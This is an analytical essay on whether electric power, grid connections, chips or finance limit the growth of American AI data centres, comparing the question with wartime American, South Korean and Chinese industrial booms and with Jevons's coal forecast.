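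The forecasts by the IEA and by Smith and colleagues differ by more than their different scopes can explain. If both were right, American data centres would account for almost nine-tenths of the world's growth in data-centre electricity use between 2025 and 2030. Smith and colleagues note that in 2025 the IEA forecast only about 430 terawatt-hours for the United States in 2030, and they attribute the gap to different assumptions about deliveries of servers and chips. Their model also ignores any change in the availability of grid power, while the IEA thinks that bottlenecks have made faster growth less likely in the next few years. Smith and colleagues' figure of 649 terawatt-hours is therefore closer to what data centres would use if they could get the power.

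Energy use has also grown more slowly than capacity. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, a doubling time of 1.7 years, although the capacity of the newest sites was doubling in under a year. The electricity figure includes older sites, and operators fill new buildings with servers gradually.

Servers also spend much of their time waiting for users. Smith and colleagues assume that by 2030 servers answering requests will run at 20% of their maximum computing level on average, and that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. If a server at full load draws all its rated power, its average is

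0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 20% = 36% of the rating.

If both assumptions rise to 30%, the average is 51%, and the forecast for 2030 rises from 649 to 782 terawatt-hours with no additional equipment. Smith and colleagues found almost no measurements of how busy these servers are, so these assumptions are among the weakest parts of the forecast.

The 649 terawatt-hours amount to an average of 74 gigawatts. Data centres use only about half of the grid connection capacity they request, so Smith and colleagues estimate that they would need 148 gigawatts of it. S&P Global (2026) forecasts almost the same amount of American data-centre capacity for 2030, 152 gigawatts, up from 62 in March 2026.

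### Data centres and the growth of the grid

World electricity demand grew by 3% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Demand from data centres grew almost six times as fast but accounted for less than a tenth of the total increase.

Data centres' share of electricity use is larger in the United States. Smith and colleagues expect it to be 11.8% in 2030. They combine their forecast with one from NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, and conclude that data centres would account for a third of the growth in electricity use from 2024 to 2030. Total use would then have to grow by about 5% a year.

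*A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports an analysis by the insurance broker Howden, which found that the power going to American data centres has risen by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by 2% a year. These growth rates differ by about a factor of ten, but data centres took about 5% of grid capacity in 2025. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* therefore misstates the finding when it claims that demand is ten times the supply.

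If data centres use a share s of the grid's electricity and their demand grows by 19% a year, they add 19% × s to total demand each year. At a share of 5%, that is 0.95%, less than half of the grid's own growth. But at these rates their share doubles every four and a half years, so after about five years data centres alone would absorb all the new capacity, and after 19 they would need the entire grid.

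The 19% average is also high partly because demand started from a very small base. Growth at that rate for 25 years multiplies demand by 77, so data centres must have taken only about 0.1% of grid capacity in 2000. The 2% figure describes what utilities built when demand was nearly flat, so it is weak evidence of how fast they could build if customers paid them to. However, Arshad quotes Rob Gramlich of the consulting firm Grid Strategies as saying that utilities "got out of practice" after 25 years of little growth.

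Howden also calculated that if data centres kept to 5% of grid capacity until 2030, they would need to get as much as 58% of their power, about 110 gigawatts, from outside the grid. The growth rates alone give a similar result, since with grid capacity growing 2% a year and data-centre demand growing 19%, the grid would meet only 46% of demand after five years, (1.02/1.19)⁵, leaving 54% to come from elsewhere. Howden considers a constant 5% share unlikely. The share is not fixed, and it has been rising for years.

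### What delays a new site

A developer who wants grid power must first request a connection. The grid operator then studies how the new site would change the flow of power and which lines or substations need upgrading. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, explains that operators mostly handle requests in the order they arrive, so a promising project can wait behind others that may never be built. Power plants go through a similar process, and their median wait for a connection rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. For American power projects that opened in 2025, the median time from request to operation, including construction, was five years, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*.

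Data centres can wait longer for a grid connection than they take to build. Rabobank puts the wait at 36 to 84 months and construction at 12 to 24 months. The property consultancy JLL puts the average wait in the main data-centre markets at more than four years. Lisay (2026), in *Data center power demand is outpacing the grid tenfold*, reports that power constraints extend build times by as much as 72 months.

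Such waits are especially awkward for customers who grow quickly. If a company's power needs double every ten months, a connection it requests today and receives in three years must supply 12 times its present needs. With a five-year wait, it must supply 64 times its present needs. Nobody can forecast that far ahead with any confidence, so developers have good reason to request too much power or to apply in several places.

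Their requests then lengthen the queue. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that after the utility Ohio Power began requiring financial commitments from large customers, its list of requested connections shrank by more than half, from over 30 gigawatts to 13. BloombergNEF adds that most such reforms are too new to show whether they shorten the wait.

If the study finds that the local grid is too weak, the site may need new transmission lines. High-voltage lines often take more than a decade from planning to operation, according to Data Center Frontier's *AI is a Positive Catalyst for Grid Growth*. Substations need transformers, and a developer who tries to avoid the grid needs gas turbines or other generators. The IEA reports that turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025 and considers turbines a bottleneck.

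| Step | Reported time | Mostly queue time or construction lag? |
|---|---|---|
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years | Construction |
| Connecting it to the grid | 3–7 years | Queue, then grid upgrades |
| Large transformer | 1–3 years | Queue, with about three months of manufacturing |
| Large gas turbine | 2–4 years | Queue |
| High-voltage transmission line | often over 10 years | Planning and permits, then construction |

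These steps can overlap, so the total wait may be shorter than the sum of their times. Waiting is most expensive when a finished site sits idle with its chips installed. Smith and colleagues assume that an AI server lasts five years, so a year without power wastes a fifth of its life, and by then new chips are about 40% more efficient.

Labour shortages and local opposition can cause further delays. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports that shortages of skilled labour and equipment threaten even projects backed by large technology companies. Local opposition has become much more effective. On 3 November 2026, American voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that summer, 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area.

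Unlike a queue, a hostile vote may not be resolved by waiting. Developers can move elsewhere, and S&P Global observes that new projects are already shifting towards less crowded parts of the grid. The 41 measures cover only a few places, and opponents are more likely to force a vote where feeling is already strong. The results show that developers have trouble winning such votes, but provide little evidence of how many acceptable sites remain.

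### Is power holding AI back?

Many people in the industry think electric power limits AI computing today. Gillett quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that every future data centre will be "power-limited", and Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50 to 60% of American data-centre projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules that developers hope for. However, projects can also miss their schedules because equipment arrives late, electricians are scarce or the schedule was unrealistic.

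Electricity prices offer more direct but mixed evidence of scarcity. Arshad describes a study in which Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centres raised wholesale prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. Wholesale power makes up 30 to 50% of a household bill, so a 20% rise would add 6 to 10% to the bill if suppliers passed all of it on. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale prices rose by 76% in the year to early 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that increase to data centres.

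Ostrovsky, however, cites a 2025 Berkeley Lab study in which states with faster growth in electricity use tended to have lower retail prices. Virginia, which has the largest cluster of data centres in the world, was among the states where prices often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. Utilities there could spread the cost of existing equipment over more sales. This works only while they have spare capacity, so the older retail data and the newer wholesale data may both be right. Some analysts also blame the 76% rise on bad demand forecasts by the regional grid operator.

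Higher power prices do not necessarily limit AI, since they may mean that data centres are outbidding other customers. Feng and You calculated that the growth of data centres on four American grids caused $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs in 2025, of which the data centres paid $3.12 billion. Other customers paid the rest, which makes growth cheaper for AI companies but also makes everyone else less willing to support it.

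Gillett agrees that electricity is the main bottleneck, but he thinks the country has enough power and that the difficulty is connecting data centres and new plants to the grid. Grids need enough capacity for the few hours of the year when demand peaks, so much of that capacity sits idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports an estimate that the grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut 0.25% from their yearly electricity use by partly shutting down at peak times. A site could do this by halving its power use for 44 hours a year.

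Even without such cuts, the grid has some spare capacity. S&P Global finds about 70 gigawatts of surplus generating capacity in the tightest hours, compared with about 85 gigawatts of data-centre requests by 2030. The apparent shortfall is about 15 gigawatts, but S&P Global warns that the real constraint is tighter. Grids need reserves for breakdowns, and spare capacity in one state is of little use to a data centre in another without the lines to carry the power.

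Some utilities now offer connections they can interrupt when the grid is strained. Data centres could accept these if they had batteries or could move their work elsewhere. Ostrovsky concedes that if this were easy, operators would already be doing it. But the large potential gain from a few dozen hours of flexibility suggests that rules and engineering, more than a lack of power plants, limit how much AI the American grid can serve over the next few years.

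### Generating power on site

Developers can also avoid the queue by building their own power plants. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. SemiAnalysis finds that on-site power is often the most attractive choice for new sites of a gigawatt or more, partly because utilities in many cases pay no penalty for connecting a customer late. A study by the research firm Cleanview found that a third of planned American data centres would have their own power, mostly from gas, according to E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

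S&P Global estimates the full cost of on-site power at $160 to $170 per megawatt-hour, at least twice the usual grid price for large customers. A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in load. The IEA calculates that the capacity of its gas plant must exceed the site's demand by 30 to 70%.

The extra cost matters little to an AI company, because chips cost so much more than electricity. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 gigawatts and cost well over $40 billion. If the owners write off $40 billion over five years, the site costs $8 billion a year before electricity. Running at full power all year, it would use 10.5 terawatt-hours, which costs about $0.9 billion at $82 per megawatt-hour and $1.7 billion at $165. Doubling the price of power therefore raises the total yearly cost by about a tenth. The additional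 $0.9 billion a year equals about six weeks of the site's costs before electricity, so paying double for power is worthwhile if it lets the site open much more than six weeks sooner.

Buyers may be willing to pay, but turbines are scarce, and while they remain so the IEA doubts that on-site gas is a faster route for large numbers of data centres. By its count, only about a fifth of the American projects had started clearing land or building. It expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts of data-centre demand by 2030. S&P Global expects on-site power to meet about a quarter of new demand, or 22 gigawatts on its own capacity forecast. Both forecasts are far below the 110 gigawatts in Howden's calculation.

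AI companies can outbid other buyers for turbines and transformers because they need only part of the world's supply. If every industry were doubling each year, all of them would need more equipment at once, and higher bids would only change who received it. The current boom therefore suggests that AI computing can grow quickly over the next few years, but it is much weaker evidence that an entire economy could.

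### Chips and finance as rival limits

If power were the only limit on AI computing, chips would sit unused, whereas a shortage of chips alone would leave buildings with power empty. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as greater than supply, so buyers evidently expect to find power for more chips than they can get. The IEA reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Analysts at the market research firm IDC also told Smith and colleagues that the supply of the silicon dies inside the chips was constraining the market.

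Growth in power use at the leading companies has not slowed much so far. OpenAI used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 in 2025, roughly tripling each year. Epoch AI reports that the company expects to use a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power use would grow 2.5-fold a year. The electricity shortage has not stopped this growth, though the companies might have grown faster with easier access to power.

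If AI's power supply stopped growing, computing capacity could still grow as operators replaced old chips with new ones that do more computation per joule. If that efficiency improved by 40% a year, capacity would double about every two years instead of every seven months. Growth would be slower at first if operators kept their old chips for the full five years.

Money could become the tighter limit later in the decade. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and the IEA expects this to rise a further 75% in 2026, to over $700 billion. If spending kept growing by 75% a year, it would reach about $6.6 trillion in 2030, which is about a fifth of America's present GDP and more than all private investment in the country today. Citigroup, as quoted by Arshad, projects that large technology companies will spend more than $2.8 trillion on AI infrastructure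 through 2029, about the same as four years of spending at the 2026 level.

The IEA says investment is already too large for companies to fund from their own resources, so it depends on what lenders and shareholders expect AI to earn. The three limits also affect one another. A bank is less likely to finance a site without a power connection, and a turbine maker is less likely to build a factory if it doubts that the data centres will be funded.

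### The United States and China

China can add power much faster than the United States. According to *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, China added 434 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025, while the United States added 53 gigawatts of large-scale generation and storage. The newsletter acknowledges that the two figures do not measure the same thing. Wind and solar plants run well below capacity on average, and batteries generate no electricity. But if China's new plants run at a fifth of their capacity on average, they supply 87 gigawatts, almost three times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. Most of that electricity goes to other users, but AI would need only a small part of it.

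China has far less computing to connect to the grid. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cheap and plentiful electricity can make up for inefficient chips, which need more power for the same work, but not for a lack of chips. Comparing one site from each country is crude, but it suggests that chips are the main limit in China, while American developers face shortages of both chips and grid connections.

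## Wartime and catch-up booms: how fast physical capacity has grown

Nobody can yet tell how much a shortage of power is slowing AI, because the boom is still under way. Older booms are easier to judge. The United States rearmed between 1940 and 1944, South Korea industrialised within a generation, and China doubled its electricity output between 2000 and 2006. All three ran into shortages while trying hard to build quickly.

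### How to tell whether a bottleneck slowed growth

Almost every boom produces a shortage of something, so a shortage alone does not prove that growth would otherwise have been faster. Several kinds of evidence help:

- Rationing means that customers cannot get all they would buy at the going price. It can outlast the scarcity, because agencies are slow to give up controls.
- Queues lengthen when orders outrun output, but also when nervous customers order twice.
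- Prices of a scarce input should jump. Where the government fixes the price, the value of a ration ticket is a better guide.
- Idle plant downstream, such as a finished factory with no metal to work on, shows which input was missing.
- Output should speed up once supply of the missing input catches up.

Idle plant and a later recovery are the most convincing evidence, because the other signs also appear when customers are competing for the input with little effect on total output.

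### The United States, 1940–44

In May 1940 President Roosevelt asked for factories that could make 50,000 planes, which people at the time thought fantastic. American factories made 96,359 in 1944. The count comes from *War Production in 1944* (1945), a report by the War Production Board, which directed the mobilisation from January 1942. The doubling times in the table are calculated from the report's figures.

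| Output | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Doubling time, 1941–44 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output (billions of 1939 dollars) | 111 | 121 | 132 | 135 | 10.6 |
| Munitions (billions of dollars at 1943 costs) | 8.5 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 | 1.0 |
| Synthetic rubber (thousand long tons) | 8 | 22 | 232 | 753 | 0.5 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 807 | 1,413 | 2,361 | 2,179 | 2.1 |
| Steel (million short tons) | 83 | 86 | 89 | 90 | 26 |
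| Refined copper (thousand short tons) | 1,296 | 1,402 | 1,402 | 1,313 | 160 |

Aluminium output doubled in 1.3 years up to its peak in 1943, and fell in 1944 because the armed forces needed less. Electricity output rose from about 130 billion kilowatt-hours in 1939 to 231 billion in 1944, a doubling time of six years.

The figures for total output are the least certain. Landon-Lane and Rockoff's *The Paradox of Planning* (1996) reproduces later estimates by the economist John Kendrick, in which GDP grew by 52% between 1940 and 1944, a doubling time of 6.6 years, or 7.4 counting from 1941. Higgs objects in *Wartime Prosperity?* that some of the wartime statistics are inaccurate and others make little sense for a command economy. Prices are a poor guide to value when the government fixes them and is the only buyer of weapons such as tanks.

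Munitions output could double every year because it took resources from the rest of the economy. Between 1941 and 1944, annual war output rose by $44 billion at 1939 prices. Growth in total output supplied $24 billion of that, and the other $20 billion came from cuts in non-war output. Consumers bought nearly as much in total as before, but their purchases of durable goods fell by more than half.

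Extra workers explain only part of the growth. Unemployment fell from 5.0 million to 0.8 million, but the armed forces took almost 10 million people, so civilian employment rose by only about 5%. Landon-Lane and Rockoff report that munitions employment grew from 6.1 million in September 1941 to 10.2 million two years later, while output per worker almost quadrupled. New workers had learned their jobs by then, and factories were making long runs of the same model.

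The bottleneck moved as production grew. After the fall of France in 1940, factory buildings and machine tools (the machines that cut and shape metal parts) were scarcest. Once the tools were in place, factories could use more metal than the mills could make. When metal became more plentiful, factories ran short of components such as bearings, valves and small motors. By 1944 the War Production Board considered labour the only resource that was really scarce.

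There is also some evidence that plant sat idle. *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of the war effort, quotes the historian Alan Milward's complaint that the government helped to build entire factories that had no chance of getting the raw materials they needed. Spending on new plant peaked at $21.8 billion in 1942, but some of the large projects came into operation only in late 1943 or 1944, up to two years after construction began.

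Electricity was not a serious bottleneck, at least by 1944, when the War Production Board reported no important shortage, although aluminium smelting alone had used about 18 billion kilowatt-hours in 1943, or 8% of the US supply. Power companies kept up partly by putting off maintenance, and year-round daylight saving time avoided the need for about a gigawatt of new capacity. These measures helped for a few years but could not have supported repeated doublings.

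Copper production was harder to expand. American mines could not sustain their peak output of 1942 and 1943, which the CIA's *Strategic Materials in World War II* attributes to the loss of skilled workers and shortages of machinery and ore ready for mining. More workers would have directly solved only the first problem.

### The feasibility dispute of 1942

Early in 1942 the American armed services wanted to equip 14 million people and invade Europe the following year. Robert Nathan, who chaired the War Production Board's planning committee, asked the economist Simon Kuznets whether the economy could produce enough to do this. Kuznets headed the committee's research section, according to committee minutes published by the Board.

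Kuznets began with the economy as a whole. Total output could not rise much further once everyone available had a job, and part of it had to go to civilians. The armed forces could have at most the rest, however urgent their orders. In 1942, for example, the economy produced $121 billion of goods and services at 1939 prices, of which non-war uses took $85 billion. A war programme of more than the remaining $36 billion would have required either deeper cuts for civilians or more workers than were available.

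He then checked particular inputs. The Hoover Institution's review, *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, summarises his findings of March 1942:

- Rubber, nickel and explosives would run short that year, and the munitions programme for 1943 seemed impossible because of shortages of copper, zinc and other materials.
- Some types of machine tool were so scarce that manufacturers would need more than two years to make the number required in 1942.
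- The combined needs of the armed forces, war industries and civilian industries exceeded the possible supply of labour.

Nathan recommended spreading the 1942 goals over a longer period, which meant postponing the invasion until at least 1944. General Brehon Somervell, the army's chief supply officer, replied that the data were unreliable and that the report should "be carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men". The argument lasted into the autumn, and the economists won. The armed forces peaked at about 12 million people instead of 14 million, and *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) traces a key decision about their size to this dispute.

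Events supported Kuznets on total output. For the first 20 months after the United States entered the war, more types of munitions were behind schedule than on schedule, even with lower goals. Output of individual materials could grow much faster than the total. The government planned to raise magnesium output to about 49 million pounds a month, a goal the War Production Board later called fantastically high, and producers reached 42 million in January 1944. By the end of 1943, the expected aluminium shortage had become a surplus, partly because output had nearly tripled and partly because the services had cut their aircraft orders.

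### Rationing steel, copper and aluminium

The government first tried to manage shortages by ranking contracts. Factories had to complete an order rated A-1 before one rated A-2. But officials had a strong incentive to give their own projects the top rating, and contractors passed that rating on to their suppliers. An A-1 rating soon gave its holder little more than permission to look for materials, or a "hunting license", as Landon-Lane and Rockoff put it.

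The Controlled Materials Plan, announced in November 1942, replaced the rankings with quantities for three metals. It worked in four steps:

1. Subcontractors listed the steel, copper and aluminium that went into each unit of their product. They sent the lists to the main contractors, who added their own needs and reported the total to the agency they worked for, such as the Navy Department.
2. The agencies sent their totals to the War Production Board, which compared them with the mills' expected output and gave each agency an allotment.
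3. Each agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, who kept what they needed and passed the rest to their subcontractors.
4. Every order for metal carried an allotment number, in effect a ration ticket, which the mills honoured. Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

Rationing three metals was supposed to restrain demand for everything else. If the navy received enough steel for only nine of the ten ships it wanted, it would also need fewer engines and welders. In the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, but the mills expected to supply only 15.4 million. The Board allotted about 16.7 million, more than the expected supply, perhaps to keep the mills under pressure.

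The totals did not show differences between products. The plan divided aluminium into 21 classes, since a factory that needs sheet cannot use wire. In late 1944 aircraft makers ran short of sheet, although aluminium overall was plentiful. They had cut their orders that summer because they expected the war in Europe to end, so the mills had laid off workers and could not quickly replace them.

Many historians have credited the plan with the success of the mobilisation, but Landon-Lane and Rockoff think it came too late to explain that success. The U.S. Naval Institute (1943) dates the plan's partial operation to April 1943 and its full operation to July, by which time munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. Statistical tests show that munitions growth sped up in January 1942, just after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and slowed at the end of 1943, but they detect no general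 acceleration when the plan took effect.

The unused ration tickets are better evidence. In late 1943, the agencies issued contractors tickets for 12% less aluminium than the mills expected to supply. If aluminium had been scarce, contractors would have wanted every ticket they could get. Metals were short in 1942, but new mills had largely ended the shortage before rationing was fully in force. Landon-Lane and Rockoff conclude that the slow start may simply reflect the time needed to build factories. They compare the mobilisation to a gold rush, in which high profits drew in companies and workers without much central direction.

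### South Korea's capital stock

Wartime America mostly redirected an existing industrial economy, while South Korea had to build one. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* gives the growth of its physical capital as about 13.2% a year at the peak of the boom. That figure is too low for the peak. Young (1994), in *The Tyranny of Numbers*, calculated continuous growth rates for the economy outside agriculture:

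| Period | Output (per year) | Workers (per year) | Capital (per year) | Doubling time of capital (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–70 | 0.144 | 0.095 | 0.167 | 4.2 |
| 1970–75 | 0.096 | 0.052 | 0.121 | 5.7 |
| 1975–80 | 0.094 | 0.040 | 0.158 | 4.4 |
| 1980–85 | 0.087 | 0.031 | 0.102 | 6.8 |
| 1985–90 | 0.109 | 0.061 | 0.105 | 6.6 |
| **1966–90** | **0.104** | **0.054** | **0.129** | **5.4** |

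The average of 0.129 is equivalent to ordinary growth of 13.8% a year, so 13.2% is close to the average for the whole 24 years. Capital grew fastest in the late 1960s, at about 18% a year. The early rates are less reliable because Korean investment data begin only in 1953, and Young had to estimate how much capital existed before then.

Korea's growth depended on how much it invested and how much output each unit of capital produced. If investment is a share i of output Y, and a fraction d of the capital stock K wears out each year, capital grows at

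g = i × Y/K − d.

Korea's investment share rose from about 5% in the early 1950s to 20% in the mid-1960s and nearly 40% by 1991. But output per unit of capital (Y/K) fell by about 45% between 1966 and 1990, because capital grew more than twice as fast as the number of workers. Korea had to save a growing share of its income to offset this, and capital still grew more slowly in the 1980s than in the late 1960s.

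Farm workers moving into towns and women taking paid jobs relieved the labour shortage, and better education added about another 1% a year to the effective supply of labour. None of these changes could continue indefinitely. Young found that productivity growth, the part of output growth that more capital and labour could not explain, added only 1.6% a year to output.

Korea's investment share rose gradually, whereas the standard growth model predicts that a poor country will invest heavily at first and then less as it catches up. Chang and Hornstein (2013), in *Transition Dynamics in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explain the gradual rise partly by the large role of farming, which used little capital. The part of the economy that could use machines started small, much like the automated sector in the transition models described earlier.

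Some parts of the Korean economy grew faster than the whole. Manufacturing output doubled every 3.4 years in the late 1960s. The combined capital in mining, utilities and construction doubled every 2.6 years.

### China's electricity since 2000

The *Speed limit* post also reports that China's electricity production grew by an average of 14.2% a year from 2004 to 2007. Official figures support a similar rate. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Electricity Balance Sheet* puts output at 1,911 terawatt-hours in 2003 and 2,500 in 2005, and Asia Pulse's *China's Installed Power Capacity Exceeds 600 GWs in 2006* (2007) gives 2,834 for 2006. From 2003 to 2006, output grew by 14% a year, a rate that doubles it in 5.3 years.

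This growth took place during and just after a severe power shortage. China had too many power plants after the Asian financial crisis of 1997, so the government banned new ones until 1999, according to Power Magazine's *China Wrestles with Power Shortages*. Demand then recovered much faster than officials had expected. Wang (2006), in *This year will see end of power shortages*, attributes much of the increase in demand to steel, aluminium and other energy-intensive industries.

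Based on yearly growth rates from RAP, a group that advises governments on energy regulation, electricity demand rose by 56% from 1999 to 2003, while generating capacity rose by only 29%. The average plant therefore had to produce about 21% more. Spare capacity made this possible at first, but by 2003 it was gone and 22 provinces were short of power.

China's power shortage meets most of the criteria for a bottleneck. *China's Electric Power Demand and Supply in 2005* (Ni, 2006) describes restrictions on electricity use, and NS Energy's *Surge in capacity growth set to deliver excess by 2005* reports that factories in Zhejiang and Jiangsu had to cut production in 2004. Prices can't be used to judge how scarce power was because the government capped them.

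China ended the shortage by building more power plants. The central government let local governments approve new plants and split the state power company into five generating companies and two grid companies. Developers added more than 237 gigawatts of capacity between 2003 and 2006. According to China Daily (2006), the number of provinces short of power fell from 25 at the start of 2005 to nine in January 2006 and four that June. Capacity grew by 20% in 2006 alone, a rate that would double it in 3.8 years.

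However, electricity output did not grow faster when the shortage eased. It grew by 15% in 2004, when the shortage was at its worst, and by about 13% in both 2005 and 2006. Individual factories clearly lost production, but there is little sign that the shortage greatly reduced the country's total electricity use. Steel and aluminium makers may have been growing more slowly by 2006 for other reasons, which would hide some of the recovery.

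An earlier power shortage in China lasted nearly 20 years, until 1996, and many factories could run normally only two or three days a week. Even so, electricity output almost quadrupled between 1978 and 1995, a doubling time of 8.7 years. Persistent power cuts can therefore accompany fast growth, although other countries have stagnated under them.

Later shortages had a different cause, and building more coal plants would not have solved them. From 2008 China had enough power plants, but coal became expensive while the government kept the price of electricity fixed. Many generators lost money on every unit they sold and shut plants down. By 2011 Zhejiang was short of 8.8 gigawatts, or 19% of its demand. The 2021 shortage was similar. Coal was scarce and expensive, electricity prices were capped, and some provinces also cut power to factories to meet energy-saving targets.

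China's power capacity also kept doubling for decades. It grew from 1.85 gigawatts in 1949 to 713 gigawatts in 2007, according to a paper on the U.S. Department of Justice website. That is more than eight doublings in 58 years, or one about every 6.7 years.

### Why single industries grow faster than whole economies

At their fastest, the American and Korean economies doubled their output in about five to seven years, and the Chinese power system doubled in four to five. Single industries doubled in six months to about three years. A small industry can draw workers, metal and machinery from larger ones, which a whole economy cannot do.

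An industry can outgrow the economy only until it becomes a large part of it. If its share of output is s, it grows at a rate g and the economy grows at G, it would take over everything after

t = ln(1/s) / (g − G) years.

American war output was 9% of total output in 1941. If it had grown as fast as munitions did over the next three years, at 0.66 per year, while the economy grew at 0.065 per year, it would have made up the entire economy in four years. Instead, its share levelled off at about 40%.

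Binder expects the power supply of an automated economy to take four to five years to double the first time, about as fast as China expanded its power system. He expects later doublings to take about a year each, and no country has come close to that rate.

### A ceiling, or the result of scarce labour?

These records can be read as a rough upper limit on how fast physical capacity can grow. Three countries with strong motives and governments willing to intervene all took at least four years to double their capital or power supply. According to the *Speed limit* post, the economist Ege Erdil, who expects AI to take decades to transform the economy, implicitly assumes a similar limit on how fast chip production, energy supply and physical capital can grow. Even at Korea's peak rate, capital would grow only about fivefold in ten years.

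The post replies that capital could grow faster than it ever has if the skilled labour that goes into equipment were free. Korea's record supports this argument, because output per unit of capital kept falling there mainly for lack of workers.

The growth equation roughly shows how much difference more labour would have made. In the early 1980s, Korea invested about 30% of its output and its capital grew by about 10% a year. If 5% of the capital stock wore out each year, yearly output was about half the capital stock. If Korea had reinvested all its output and its workforce had grown as fast as its capital, its capital would have grown at 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 per year and doubled every year and a half. That is close to Binder's estimate for the American economy if equipment is used as much as it is now.

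This calculation assumes that Korea could have turned all its output into useful capital. Korea could also buy machines and designs from richer countries, but a world economy doubling every year would have to make all its own equipment.

The American evidence on labour is weaker. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that, from January 1942 until the peak of production, munitions output grew faster when more people were out of work. Halving unemployment was associated with a fall of about 6 percentage points in monthly growth. But unemployment was falling in the same months that factories were approaching the output the armed forces wanted, so the effects of scarcer labour and weakening demand are hard to separate. The aluminium industry stopped growing in 1943 for lack of orders, so its record does not show how much further it could have expanded.

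Other delays in these booms had little to do with a shortage of workers. Some large American plants took up to two years to start operating, and copper mines lacked ore ready to extract. China's power shortage began with a bad forecast and a ban on building power plants. Robots might build faster and prepare more ore, but they would not stop a government from misjudging demand. In an economy that doubled every year, a three-year ban like China's would leave the power supply at an eighth of what the economy needed.

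## Fuel and power shortages that slowed growth, and forecasts of shortage that failed

The United States, South Korea and China ran into shortages during their booms but kept growing. Other economies have lost output when fuel or power ran short, and some have prepared for growth in demand that never came. The best-known forecast of a fuel limit is from Victorian Britain.

### Jevons and British coal

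In the 1860s, Britain burned more coal than the rest of the world combined. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons asked how long its coal use could keep growing. From output records, which were reliable only from 1854, he estimated growth of 3.5% a year, a doubling every 20 years. At that rate, annual use would rise from 84 million tons in 1861 to 2,600 million in 1961, and Britain would burn about 100 billion tons in 110 years. That exceeded a geological estimate of 83 billion tons within 4,000 feet of the surface.

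The formula used earlier for exhausting a stock of fuel gives the same result. If use starts at 84 million tons a year and grows at 0.034 per year, 83 billion tons of coal lasts 103 years. At constant use it would last nearly 1,000. Jevons realised that the exact size of the stock hardly mattered, and thought that half as much coal again would postpone the peak by perhaps a generation. The formula gives a delay of only about 12 years.

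Jevons argued that coal would become more expensive to mine, not that it would run out. He called the mines "literally inexhaustible". Deep shafts tied up a lot of capital for a long time, and one at Monkwearmouth had taken 20 years to complete. He expected the price of fuel to double once the average depth of mining reached about 2,000 feet. He thought Britain would then lose its advantage over countries with cheaper coal, and that its growth would slow noticeably within a century. He gave his figure for coal use in 1961 to show what could not happen, but two royal commissions later treated it as a prediction.

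Jevons considered several ways out and rejected them:

- More efficient engines would make steam power cheaper, so people would use more of it and burn more coal in total. Economists now call this the Jevons paradox.
- Importing coal from America would take about 1,200 ships the size of the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of its day. Industry would then have to pay 8 to 12 times as much for fuel.
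- The physicist John Tyndall told him he saw "no prospect of any substitute being found for coal". Jevons thought that the special coals from which people made petroleum would soon run out.

The table compares his 3.5% growth path with actual output from FRED's *Coal Production for United Kingdom*, part of an American central bank database.

| Year | Jevons's growth path (million tons) | Actual output (million tons) |
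|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 118 | 117 |
| 1881 | 166 | 154 |
| 1891 | 235 | 186 |
| 1901 | 331 | 219 |
| 1911 | 467 | 272 |

Jevons's projection of British coal output was almost exactly right after ten years. Growth then slowed, averaging 2.3% a year between 1865 and 1913, when output peaked at 287 million tons. Output then fell by about 2% a year, according to Resilience's *Jevons' coal question*. Growth therefore ended within a century, as Jevons had predicted. But Britain had mined only about 9 billion tons since 1861, a ninth of the estimated stock, so its coal was far from physically exhausted.

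Jevons wrongly expected industrial growth to end when coal production stopped growing. The British economy is now several times larger than in 1913 and burns almost no coal. The UK government's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2* (2026) puts coal production in 2025 at 120,000 tonnes, which the mines of 1913 produced in less than four hours. His mistake was to assume that nothing could replace coal. Oil and gas did, and Britain imported much of the oil.

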